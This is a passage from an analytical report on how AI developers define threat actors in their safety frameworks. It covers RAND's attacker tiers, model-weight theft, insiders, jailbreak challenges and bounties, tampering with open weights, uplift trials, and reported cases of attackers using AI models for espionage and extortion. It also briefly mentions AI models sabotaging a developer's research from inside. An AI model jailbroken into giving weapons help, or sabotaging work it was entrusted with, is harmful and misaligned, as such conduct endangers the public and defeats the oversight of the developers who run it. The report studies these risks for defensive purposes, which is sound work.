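| Google DeepMind | None | Not given |
| Meta | None | Best practice; fully patched |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled; low-to-medium skilled; well-resourced expert | Hardened, for the expert only |
| OpenAI | None | "Reasonably hardened" at High; hardened at Critical |

In the January 2026 wordings, only Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker's skill, and three of the six describe how well protected the target is. Help for non-experts is therefore not a shared threshold, though it may be a shared concern, since the companies may describe attackers elsewhere in their frameworks, as OpenAI does.

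The Forum also notes that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though they may be able to do the most harm. It suggests as reasons that such groups might gain less from a model immediately and pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible for a state unit that already has good tools. The second is much weaker, since some states attack hospitals and power grids.

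The Forum gives clearer advice on the threat models behind the thresholds. It says companies should write detailed scenarios that "specify the threat actor", the flaws and techniques the attacker uses, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. They should also state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources the attack needs, and about how capable different attackers are, from novices to the most advanced groups.

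The Forum recommends studying past disasters and gives the Morris Worm and NotPetya as examples. A graduate student released the Morris Worm in 1988 and disabled a sizeable part of the early internet, apparently without meaning to. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Both programs spread by themselves from one computer to the next, so a scenario that described only the software would give a developer little information about who might launch a similar attack.

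The Forum also advises companies to look for the steps at which attackers get stuck and test whether a model helps with those. To follow this advice, a company has to name the attacker, because the student may get stuck at the first step and the state unit only at the last. A company that tests a model on finding zero-days is testing for help with the state unit's problem, even if it didn't intend to, and could miss a model that would greatly help the gang.

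The Forum leaves open whether a small amount of help for many novices should count in the same way as a large amount for one attacker. Google DeepMind uses expected harm, which adds together the harm from both. Amazon's cyberattack threshold refers to "a moderately skilled actor", which is ambiguous on this point, as is the "a" in its weapons threshold.

### The attackers that companies have caught

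In the best-known case so far, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

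Few of the thresholds describe an attacker like GTG-1002. Amazon's describes a much less skilled one, and neither scenario in Anthropic's system cards matches the group. Microsoft's well-resourced expert comes closest, but Microsoft's threshold requires new and effective strategies, and GTG-1002 relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. The group's campaign looks most like OpenAI's High level, because the model did work that a skilled team would otherwise have done. But the campaign doesn't show that the model had reached that level, since most of the attempted break-ins failed and people still made the main decisions.

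Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work and also helped to decide which data to take and how much to demand. One person seems to have done work that would normally take several people, so the case fits the worries about both volume and skill. In the same report, Anthropic described a ransomware seller who is much closer to Microsoft's low-skilled actor, because the seller apparently couldn't have written the ransomware without Claude.

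OpenAI and Google reported less dramatic cases in 2025. In October, OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a figure that includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Most of these users were adding AI to methods they already had. Google reported in January that government-backed hackers from more than twenty countries had used its Gemini models, mainly for research, translation and help with code, while people still ran the operations. By November 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse, both from malicious hackers and from groups trying to copy its models by training on the models' answers.

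| Reported by | Attacker | Targets | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | A few decisions per campaign |
| Anthropic, Aug 2025 | Criminal, apparently alone | At least 17 organisations | Directed the model, which did much of the work |
| OpenAI, Oct 2025 | More than 40 networks, not all of them hackers | No total given | Mostly ran operations themselves |
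| Google, Jan 2025 | State-backed groups from more than 20 countries | No total given | Ran operations themselves |

States are prominent in these reports but nearly absent from the thresholds. The reports are a poor sample of everyone who misuses a model, so this difference doesn't show that developers have chosen the wrong attackers. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a foreign intelligence service makes a more interesting report than a teenager's brief misuse. Companies can also recognise state groups more easily in some respects, because security researchers have tracked those groups' habits for years.

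The numbers don't measure how much a model helped, either. GTG-1002 might have attacked the same thirty organisations without Claude, but more slowly or with more staff. Measuring the uplift would require knowing what the group could have done with its other tools, which no company can learn from its own records. The thirty targets also can't be used to predict what a more capable model would allow, since the campaign used the models of 2025.

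Developers can see only what happens on their own services. If a ransomware gang downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, no developer will catch it, and people with the skill to do that are probably more dangerous than those who type their plans into a developer's chatbot. Even on a developer's own service, a careful state unit could divide an operation among dozens of accounts, each of which would look like a harmless customer doing routine security work.

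## Actors that safeguards are built to stop

Misuse safeguards and weight security often have to stop different attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most detailed description of the people who might steal weights. It divides attacks into five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5, and matches each tier to the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a company would need to defend against it.

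### RAND's five tiers

The table gives the upper end of each tier. The budget covers a single operation.

| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One proficient person | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
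| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1m | Major infrastructure; for the insider, access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10m | Vast infrastructure and help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1bn | State infrastructure built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

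RAND classifies operations rather than people. A skilled gang's operation is OC2 if it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, and OC3 if it spends months on one target. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A company that claims to be safe from "criminals" or "states" therefore also needs to say how much effort it expects them to make.

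The budgets understate what states can do. RAND points out that an intelligence service that already has the tools and staff pays far less for one more attack than it would if it started from nothing.

A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" an OC3 attack. The other levels correspond to attacker tiers in the same way, though systems at SL2 and SL4 are expected to stop only most attacks from their tiers. SL2 consists largely of basic security measures done well, with the weights kept on servers in guarded data centres. At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside or know about flaws nobody else has found, so it gives very few people access to the weights. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

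RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, to work out which attacks each tier could carry out. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts helped to rate how feasible each one was for each tier. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence behind the upper levels is therefore weaker than the evidence behind the lower ones, even though the upper levels protect the most dangerous models.

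### Why developers borrow the scale

None of the descriptions of weapons builders is nearly this detailed. A company can test its SL2 defences by giving one proficient hacker $10,000 and a few weeks to break in. Terms like "well-resourced" and "moderately skilled" are too vague for a similar test.

RAND wrote the scale partly for this purpose. Safety frameworks specified which threat actors a model's security should stop, but didn't yet have concrete plans for stopping them. RAND also worried that companies left to themselves could reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. But it offered its lists of defences as a starting point, not a standard for certification. A company's claim that its security is in line with SL3 is its own judgement unless an outsider has checked it.

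The scale also reduces several attributes to one number. Magic's undergraduate, who has $1m to spend on computing, would have the budget of OC3 and the staff of OC1. RAND accepts this loss of detail and suggests companies pick the tier that fits best.

The main revision came in July 2026, when *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's work from model weights to the techniques companies use to build models. It kept the five attacker tiers word for word but split the security levels into two scales, WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. A company could reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. Developers who write "SL4" in a framework now need to specify which scale they mean, though in frameworks from before July 2026 the term can only refer to weights.

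The twenty experts who took part thought that attackers at all five tiers could exploit careless staff. An amateur who could never break into a data centre might still hear about a valuable training method at a conference. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but a training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers, so the amateur couldn't do much with it.

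Nobody has updated the staff and budget figures in RAND's definitions, and AI may be making them misleading. RAND counts an operation as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals with $1m, so one person with a good enough hacking model could run an OC3 operation for much less. In 2025 a criminal, apparently working alone, used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, which suggests that this has begun. RAND's definitions would still apply, but a company that chose SL2 because it was worried about lone hackers would have chosen too low a level.

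### Whom Anthropic and Google DeepMind aim to stop

EU rules now ask developers to name threat actors in their security goals. Anthropic has done so since October 2024. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic listed the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees (with exceptions), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new kinds of attack from unknown flaws.

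For outside attackers, this is close to RAND's OC3. Like RAND, Anthropic classifies states by what they are doing, so the same hacking unit is in scope when it attacks many organizations and out of scope when it targets Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic has since stopped writing fixed standards for future models. Under its current policy, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace world-leading weapons specialists or dramatically speed up AI research, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 itself.

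Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that in April 2026 it raised its security for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the September 2025 version of the framework called for Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

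| Developer | What the security is for | Stated target | Nearest RAND tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Models below its thresholds (ASL-2) | Most opportunistic attackers | OC2 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Help with known weapons (ASL-3) | Non-state attackers and untargeted state attacks | OC3, without some insiders |
| Anthropic, July 2026, for the whole industry | Replacing weapons specialists; automating research | Roughly RAND SL4 | OC4 |
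| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Misuse | Security Level 2+ | OC2 and part of OC3 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automating AI research | Security Level 4 | OC4, if the numbering follows RAND's |

Both companies ask for much stronger security around AI research than around known weapons. A state has little use for advice on a weapon it can already make, but it would badly want a model that speeds up its own AI programme.

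### When the thief and the user are different people

In September 2025, Google DeepMind argued for fairly modest security for models that could help people build weapons, because the people who would gain most from that help are unlikely to be as good at stealing a model as a cybercrime syndicate. On RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC), these people are at OC1 or OC2 and syndicates are at OC3, so RAND's security level 2 (SL2) should be enough.

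The argument is somewhat persuasive. Few amateurs could steal a frontier model, and security measures slow down the company's own researchers, so it makes sense to apply those measures where they reduce the danger most.

The person who builds a weapon with a stolen model may not be the person who stole it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse to include harm that threat actors cause with "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltrated means stolen). This definition covers a student who uses weights that somebody else stole.

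Stolen weights are easy to pass on, and the buyer could remove most of the safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The buyer would still need to own or rent powerful computers, but wouldn't need the skill to steal the weights.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both of which people downloaded without having to steal anything.

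A syndicate that stole a model's weights might prefer not to sell them to terrorists. It could probably make more by blackmailing the developer or selling to a rival company, and it would attract much less attention from intelligence services. It might still lose the weights to other criminals, or publish them if the developer refused to pay, as extortionists do with stolen hospital records.

In a hypothetical example, if five syndicates each try to steal the weights once a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and one successful theft in ten ends with the weights online, the chance of a public leak is just under 5% a year. Even one leak would make the model available to every amateur in the world, and the developer could never take it back.

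Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers a similar case, separating a threat actor who steals the weights for private use from one who uses a version that another attacker stole and made widely available. The company thinks such a leak is unlikely, because the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This argument is reasonable if the thief offers the model through a website, but much weaker if the thief releases a file that thousands of people can copy.

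The report also doesn't discuss a private sale of the weights to one buyer, which is odd because it discusses a private sale of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's list of excluded attackers has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's argument. Anthropic excluded the most capable thieves because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That may be right about the thieves' own use of the model, but it doesn't account for use by their customers.

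The argument also assumes that people with few resources will remain bad at stealing, but they may get better at it if they can use one company's model to break into another company's systems.

Google DeepMind has partly addressed these objections. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Security Level 2+, which adds measures aimed specifically at attackers who could steal weights for somebody else. "2+" isn't a level on RAND's scale, though, so it's hard to tell whether it would stop ten professionals with $1m, and I'd want to know that before relying on it.

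### Insiders

An insider is the clearest example of someone with few resources who could still be a very capable thief. RAND puts insiders in OC3, even though they have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, because a senior researcher may already have the access a syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and it warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

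On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which presumably means skilled employees working for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

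In that footnote, Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill. A new engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department who can't get access counts as basic. The standard therefore covers employees who would first have to break into those systems, but excludes those who could most easily steal the weights.

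Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its concern about known weapons is that many people could use a model without safeguards, and the few employees able to steal one would add little to that number. Second, at the level of automated AI research that ASL-3 security was meant for, the danger came mostly from models sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about weapons makes the same mistake as Google DeepMind's, because it counts the people who might steal the weights but not the people they might pass them to. One employee who posts the weights online could give more people access to a model without safeguards than any jailbreak could. A leak is also permanent, whereas Anthropic says it can often fix a jailbreak within ten days.

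The exclusion meant that Anthropic no longer had to show that its safeguards would be enough to stop a sophisticated insider, but the measures it had already planned would still hinder one. In October 2024, it had published plans to require several people to approve access to the weights, make that access temporary, run an insider threat programme and plant fake weights as traps.

The company's 2026 recommendations go much further. Once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic says, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to do catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls on every employee and contractor, "up to and including the company's CEO". The concern extends beyond theft, since an executive might use an internal model with fewer restrictions than the public one, or secretly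 have it altered.

Restraining a chief executive is difficult because the people who run the controls usually report to the person they are supposed to control. Anthropic doesn't explain in the recommendation how a company would solve this. It also doesn't commit to solving it alone, since the recommendation is for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour, which could reveal misconduct without preventing it.

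Anthropic now counts AI systems among its insiders and plans to search logs for worrying behaviour by both models and people. A model that writes much of a company's code may have more access than most staff.

### Attackers outside a "credible governance regime"

Anthropic recommends SL4 conditionally. It says the right level depends on the strongest plausible threat actors "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces Anthropic's recommendations for the industry.

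If the United States and China both required their AI companies to follow those recommendations, and inspectors could check that they did, a Chinese company that stole an American model would have to run it under the same safeguards as the American company. The theft would be a serious commercial loss, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says actors inside such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. They would need to defend only against the strongest attacker outside it, and if that were a crime syndicate, SL3 might be enough.

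This depends partly on whether a state has accepted the rules, which is not a factor in RAND's tiers or Zhang's six attributes. Two states with identical hackers would count differently if only one had accepted the rules.

The idea has two problems. Inspectors would check companies, but intelligence agencies do much of the stealing, so a government could join the regime and still take a rival's weights for a secret military project that no inspector visits. Anthropic also doesn't define "credible", so a developer that wanted cheaper security could count a fairly weak agreement as credible.

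The other difficulty is what to do before a regime exists, when the strongest attacker is a leading cyber power running a top-priority operation. That attacker is in category OC5, which calls for security level SL5, but Anthropic suggests roughly SL4. It may think that an OC5 operation against an AI company isn't plausible, but its threshold for automated research concerns models that could upset the global balance of power. If a state can run only a handful of such operations, a model like that seems an obvious target.

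Anthropic's own plans suggest that it takes the possibility seriously, since they include ambitious research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers".

### People who try to jailbreak a model

Far more people can try to jailbreak a model than to steal it, because a jailbreak attempt requires only an account. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for released models required them to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" their capabilities. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic interpreted this as significantly obstructing the most likely routes to a weapon.

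Anthropic mainly has in mind a non-expert who is persistent in the sense of needing answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It expects the typical threat actor to put very little effort into getting past the safeguards. In the case it considers most important, the person finds a universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search and copies it.

Anthropic considers other actors less likely, including someone who discovers a universal jailbreak alone, someone who buys one on the black market, and someone who poses as a trusted customer or steals a trusted customer's access.

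The safeguards therefore depend on people who copy jailbreaks finding few to copy. In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an average of about 50 hours on the challenge. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for someone who takes 50 hours, so a skilled person has a good reason to report one instead of posting it.

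Fifty hours is not much for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. A determined amateur has the time but lacks the skill. They would also lack the feedback that Anthropic gave participants on whether their answers were good enough, so if they got past the filters, they might not notice that an answer was wrong.

Anthropic expected that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a two-month project, that could still be six to twelve days. Someone who needs advice every day would find this very frustrating, but a patient person could save up questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appeared. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might also get a complete plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. It left this case out of its main analysis because it thought sustained advice would be far more useful, though it wasn't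 confident about how likely such a case was.

The 2025 safeguards didn't have to stop a professional team, but Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry cover such teams. Anthropic says that even well-resourced and well-staffed actors should be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models that could replace weapons specialists. For models that automate research, it also includes users backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons continuously but can't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

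OpenAI says its misuse safeguards should stop people such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers", but these labels don't specify how persistent those people are. The two groups would probably behave quite differently. A terrorist with no technical background resembles Anthropic's copier, and may give up if the public jailbreaks stop working. A professional hacker might treat 50 hours of work as a normal part of the job, and might make money from it by selling the jailbreak to the terrorist.

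## How tests in system cards stand in for threat actors

Developers can't recruit terrorists or foreign spies to test a model, so they use substitutes, such as students, professional biologists or a list of exam questions. They also set the time, tools, number of attempts and budget for each test, and choose whom to compare the substitutes with. Each decision describes part of a threat actor, whether or not the system card names one.

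Suppose a company gives ten biology students two days, a laptop and a chatbot, and asks them to plan an attack. The test represents a biology student with little time and no laboratory. If the company's framework describes someone with savings and a free year, the test doesn't represent the threat actor in the framework.

RAND researchers warn in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that testers often leave unstated or document poorly. Zhang reports that they stress that very small differences in participants' expertise, resources and working conditions can have large and unexpected effects on performance. To compare two tests, a reader therefore needs to know how expert the participants were and what resources they had.

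System cards often leave out details of how human trials were run. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human trials of language models. One complained that model cards often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Companies have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but disclosing how long participants had would give a terrorist little help.

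### Automated tests

An automated test has no human participants. The model answers questions or works through tasks on a computer, and software usually marks the results. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about problems that come up in the laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can complete computer-based biology tasks that used to need an experienced biologist.

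These tests still assume a user who describes a problem as a virologist would and then follows the advice exactly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language, yet people often read the scores as a guide to how much a model would help novices. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

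In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one set of tests stands in for two very different actors. Two of the outcomes Meta wanted to avoid under its framework at the time were the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to "low and moderate skill actors" and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to high-skill actors. Meta assessed both with the same tests of knowledge and experimental design. Its overview groups the tests by whether they are public and how dangerous their subject is, and doesn't match any of them to an actor. Meta acknowledges that the tests don't cover everything that could help someone in practice. The tests also focus on biology, so they give little direct evidence about a low-skilled person who wants a chemical weapon.

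Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, criticise existing biology tests for not accounting for differences in ability between adversaries, and for mostly checking whether answers are right rather than how much better they are than what an ordinary search would find. They wrote 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons, ran them through an open model using simple jailbreaks, and had 15 experts rate the answers. Among other things, the experts estimated how likely a "general user" would be to accept each answer instead of trying again. This rating takes a human user into account, but a general user could be a history teacher or a microbiologist, and an expert may be a poor judge of what either would believe.

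Zhang suggests another way to build an actor's knowledge into an automated test, which is to give the model the steps the actor could already do alone. A microbiologist doesn't need help with basic laboratory technique, so a model that fails at it could still be very useful to them for planning. A test that required the model to do every step would miss this.

Easy questions are also becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent models have improved mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. A company still using the older questions could easily miss the difference between a model that helps students and one that helps professionals.

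### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, as an attacker would. They might ask it to plan an experiment, or they might test whether it can tell a promising idea from a useless one. According to Zhang, the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both describe such exercises.

The experts who tested Opus 4.6 seem to have found that it was a "force multiplier" for research but couldn't produce truly new insights. Those who tested Claude Mythos Preview reached a similar view, judging it useful for speeding up and broadening research.

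Specialists are the right people to imitate the expert teams in Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, but an exercise with a chatbot can't reproduce a programme with laboratories, suppliers and years of work. The specialists' verdicts are also opinions. A virologist may be right that a model would save her a month, but researchers often misjudge how long their own work will take. Each opinion has more influence when the panel is small, as it probably was for Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1.

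Experts are much less suitable as substitutes for novices, because they may dismiss as obvious an answer that a novice needs. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, so the experts' tests of GPT-5 are better evidence about the Critical threshold than about the High one.

### Uplift trials with novices

A controlled uplift trial gives one group a model, withholds it from another and compares how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND researchers use it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it similarly to the institute but without a methodological definition. A model that greatly improves exam scores may therefore provide a large uplift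 in the RAND researchers' sense but only a small uplift towards building a weapon.

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in trials with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants got notable help with acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The paper criticises earlier uplift studies for being short and having as few as 8 to 10 participants. With five people per group, one unusually able participant can change a group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

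Two larger trials have since appeared, one from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, and one led by the research group Active Site.

| | Scale AI trial | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people without a science background; 47 with one who could also program | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
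| Work | Questions and computer tasks | Five tasks in a physical laboratory |
| Model safeguards | Left on | Safety filters off |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | About 5% accuracy without models, over 17% with them | 6.6% finished the core tasks without models, 5.2% with them |

The claim that novices in the Scale AI study were about four times as accurate with models is based on an odds ratio of 4.16, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so with more time they might have outscored the novices who used models.

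On most of the tests with available data, the best model working alone did better than the novices who used models. This suggests that the novices used the models badly, and that someone with the same knowledge of biology but more practice with AI would get better results from them.

In the Active Site trial, participants worked alone, had no instruction apart from safety and AI training, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

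### Why the two results are compatible

The trials used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models can't explain much. The main difference is that novices in the Scale AI trial succeeded by submitting a correct answer, while those in the Active Site trial had to submit a sample that passed a laboratory test. Someone with a correct explanation of how to grow cells can still contaminate the dish. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

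Knowledge was still part of the problem. Participants with models struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. But 55% of those with only the internet grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This somewhat supports Brent and McKelvey's doubts that tacit knowledge is a barrier, at least for that task.

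The Active Site trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the results are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate to a quarter to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

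People with models did get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This matters for assessing the threat from a novice with unlimited time, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might well finish in a year.

Together, the trials suggest that mid-2025 models were much better at telling novices what to do than at helping them do it successfully. Neither trial can show what a novice could do with Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill at using them are both improving.

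Users can get better results from the same model as they learn to use it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with AI might show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse users' current performance with a model and their performance after several years of practice. For an open-weight model, which stays available indefinitely, performance after practice matters more.

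### How well the novices match the frameworks

The Active Site participants fit some frameworks' descriptions of threat actors much better than others. Half were from biological fields, and most of these would fit OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background". A third were from other sciences or engineering, like the civil engineer who fits Anthropic's description, though most hadn't finished a degree. The other 18% were from the humanities or other subjects and would fit only the broader descriptions, such as Amazon's non-expert.

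The participants' knowledge fits less directly with Google DeepMind's framework, which describes people by their resources. The participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory, which someone with a few hundred dollars would struggle to find. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up equipment, which might stop a real attacker before the biology began.

Both trials allowed their comparison groups to use only the internet, without AI, which fits OpenAI's 2021 baseline much better than Microsoft's.

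Motivation is harder to imitate. Meta wants to model "incentivized adversaries", but most participants in the Scale AI trial's written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for doing well. Active Site also paid by the hour but added a bonus for completing the protocol. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

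The people who stayed in the Active Site trial may resemble a determined attacker more closely than the full group does. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone who started, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the two groups.

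Neither trial tested a group of novices planning together, although Anthropic's lower threshold includes groups and Meta's framework mentions small cells. Researchers try to stop participants from sharing information because it can spoil the comparison, but members of a real cell would share information constantly. Zhang suggests testing groups over several sessions, with the work divided between members.

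Researchers also disagree about what a trial should find out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing how people's behaviour changes when they use AI, rather than treating uplift as a yes-or-no question for a statistical test. The Active Site trial supports this approach, since its record of intermediate steps was more informative than its headline result. But a safety framework requires something close to a yes-or-no answer, so a company still has to decide whether improvement on 21 of 22 steps amounts to "meaningful" help.

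### The actor in the framework and the actor in the test

The next table compares the threat actor in each developer's framework with one of the tests that developer used. Developers usually run several tests on a model, so if the one shown doesn't match the actor, others may.

| Model | Actor in the framework | Substitute in the test | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Science graduate with funding and up to a year | Novices in a short trial | Far less time |
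| Claude Opus 4.6 | State programme with expert teams | Expert red-teamers | No programme behind the experts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Moderately resourced team with expert backing | Expert red-teamers | They judged help with research; the threshold also covers deployment |
| GPT-5 | Novice, for the High threshold | Expert red-teamers | Too much knowledge |
| gpt-oss-120b | Novice, for the High threshold | Someone able to tamper with the model | Too much skill and money |
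| GPT-6 Astra | "Unilateral actors" in cyberattacks | The model with tools, in expert-led assessments | Unclear how much the experts helped |
| Code World Model | Low- and moderate-skill actors; high-skill actors | Question sets | No participants; same tests for both |

The mismatch for gpt-oss-120b is probably deliberate. OpenAI tested how well the open-weight model would withstand tampering, such as retraining to make it more dangerous. Zhang estimates that large-scale retraining of this kind costs $1m to $10m, far more than an ordinary biology student could afford. But one wealthy group could retrain the model and publish the result for any student to download. A test limited to what the student could do alone would therefore underestimate the capabilities the student might eventually have.

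A further problem with cyber tests is that someone has to build the target. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the team's biggest worries included whether its practice networks were realistic enough. The researcher asked who would care about the uplift if they weren't. A student might break into a small practice network with a model's help and still fail to break into a company whose security staff were watching.

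The same researcher had also seen a model start to refuse more requests during preparations for the trial, apparently after an unannounced update. In a three-month study, participants who started late could face a stricter model than those who started early, in which case the results would not accurately measure either version.

### Promises to match an attacker's effort

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all promise to take real attackers' resources into account when they test a model, but they promise different things.

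OpenAI promises that its tests will match the high end of what threat actors could get out of a model, given the access they would have. This might mean trying the best jailbreaks available online to represent a novice with an ordinary account, or retraining the model to represent someone who can download the weights.

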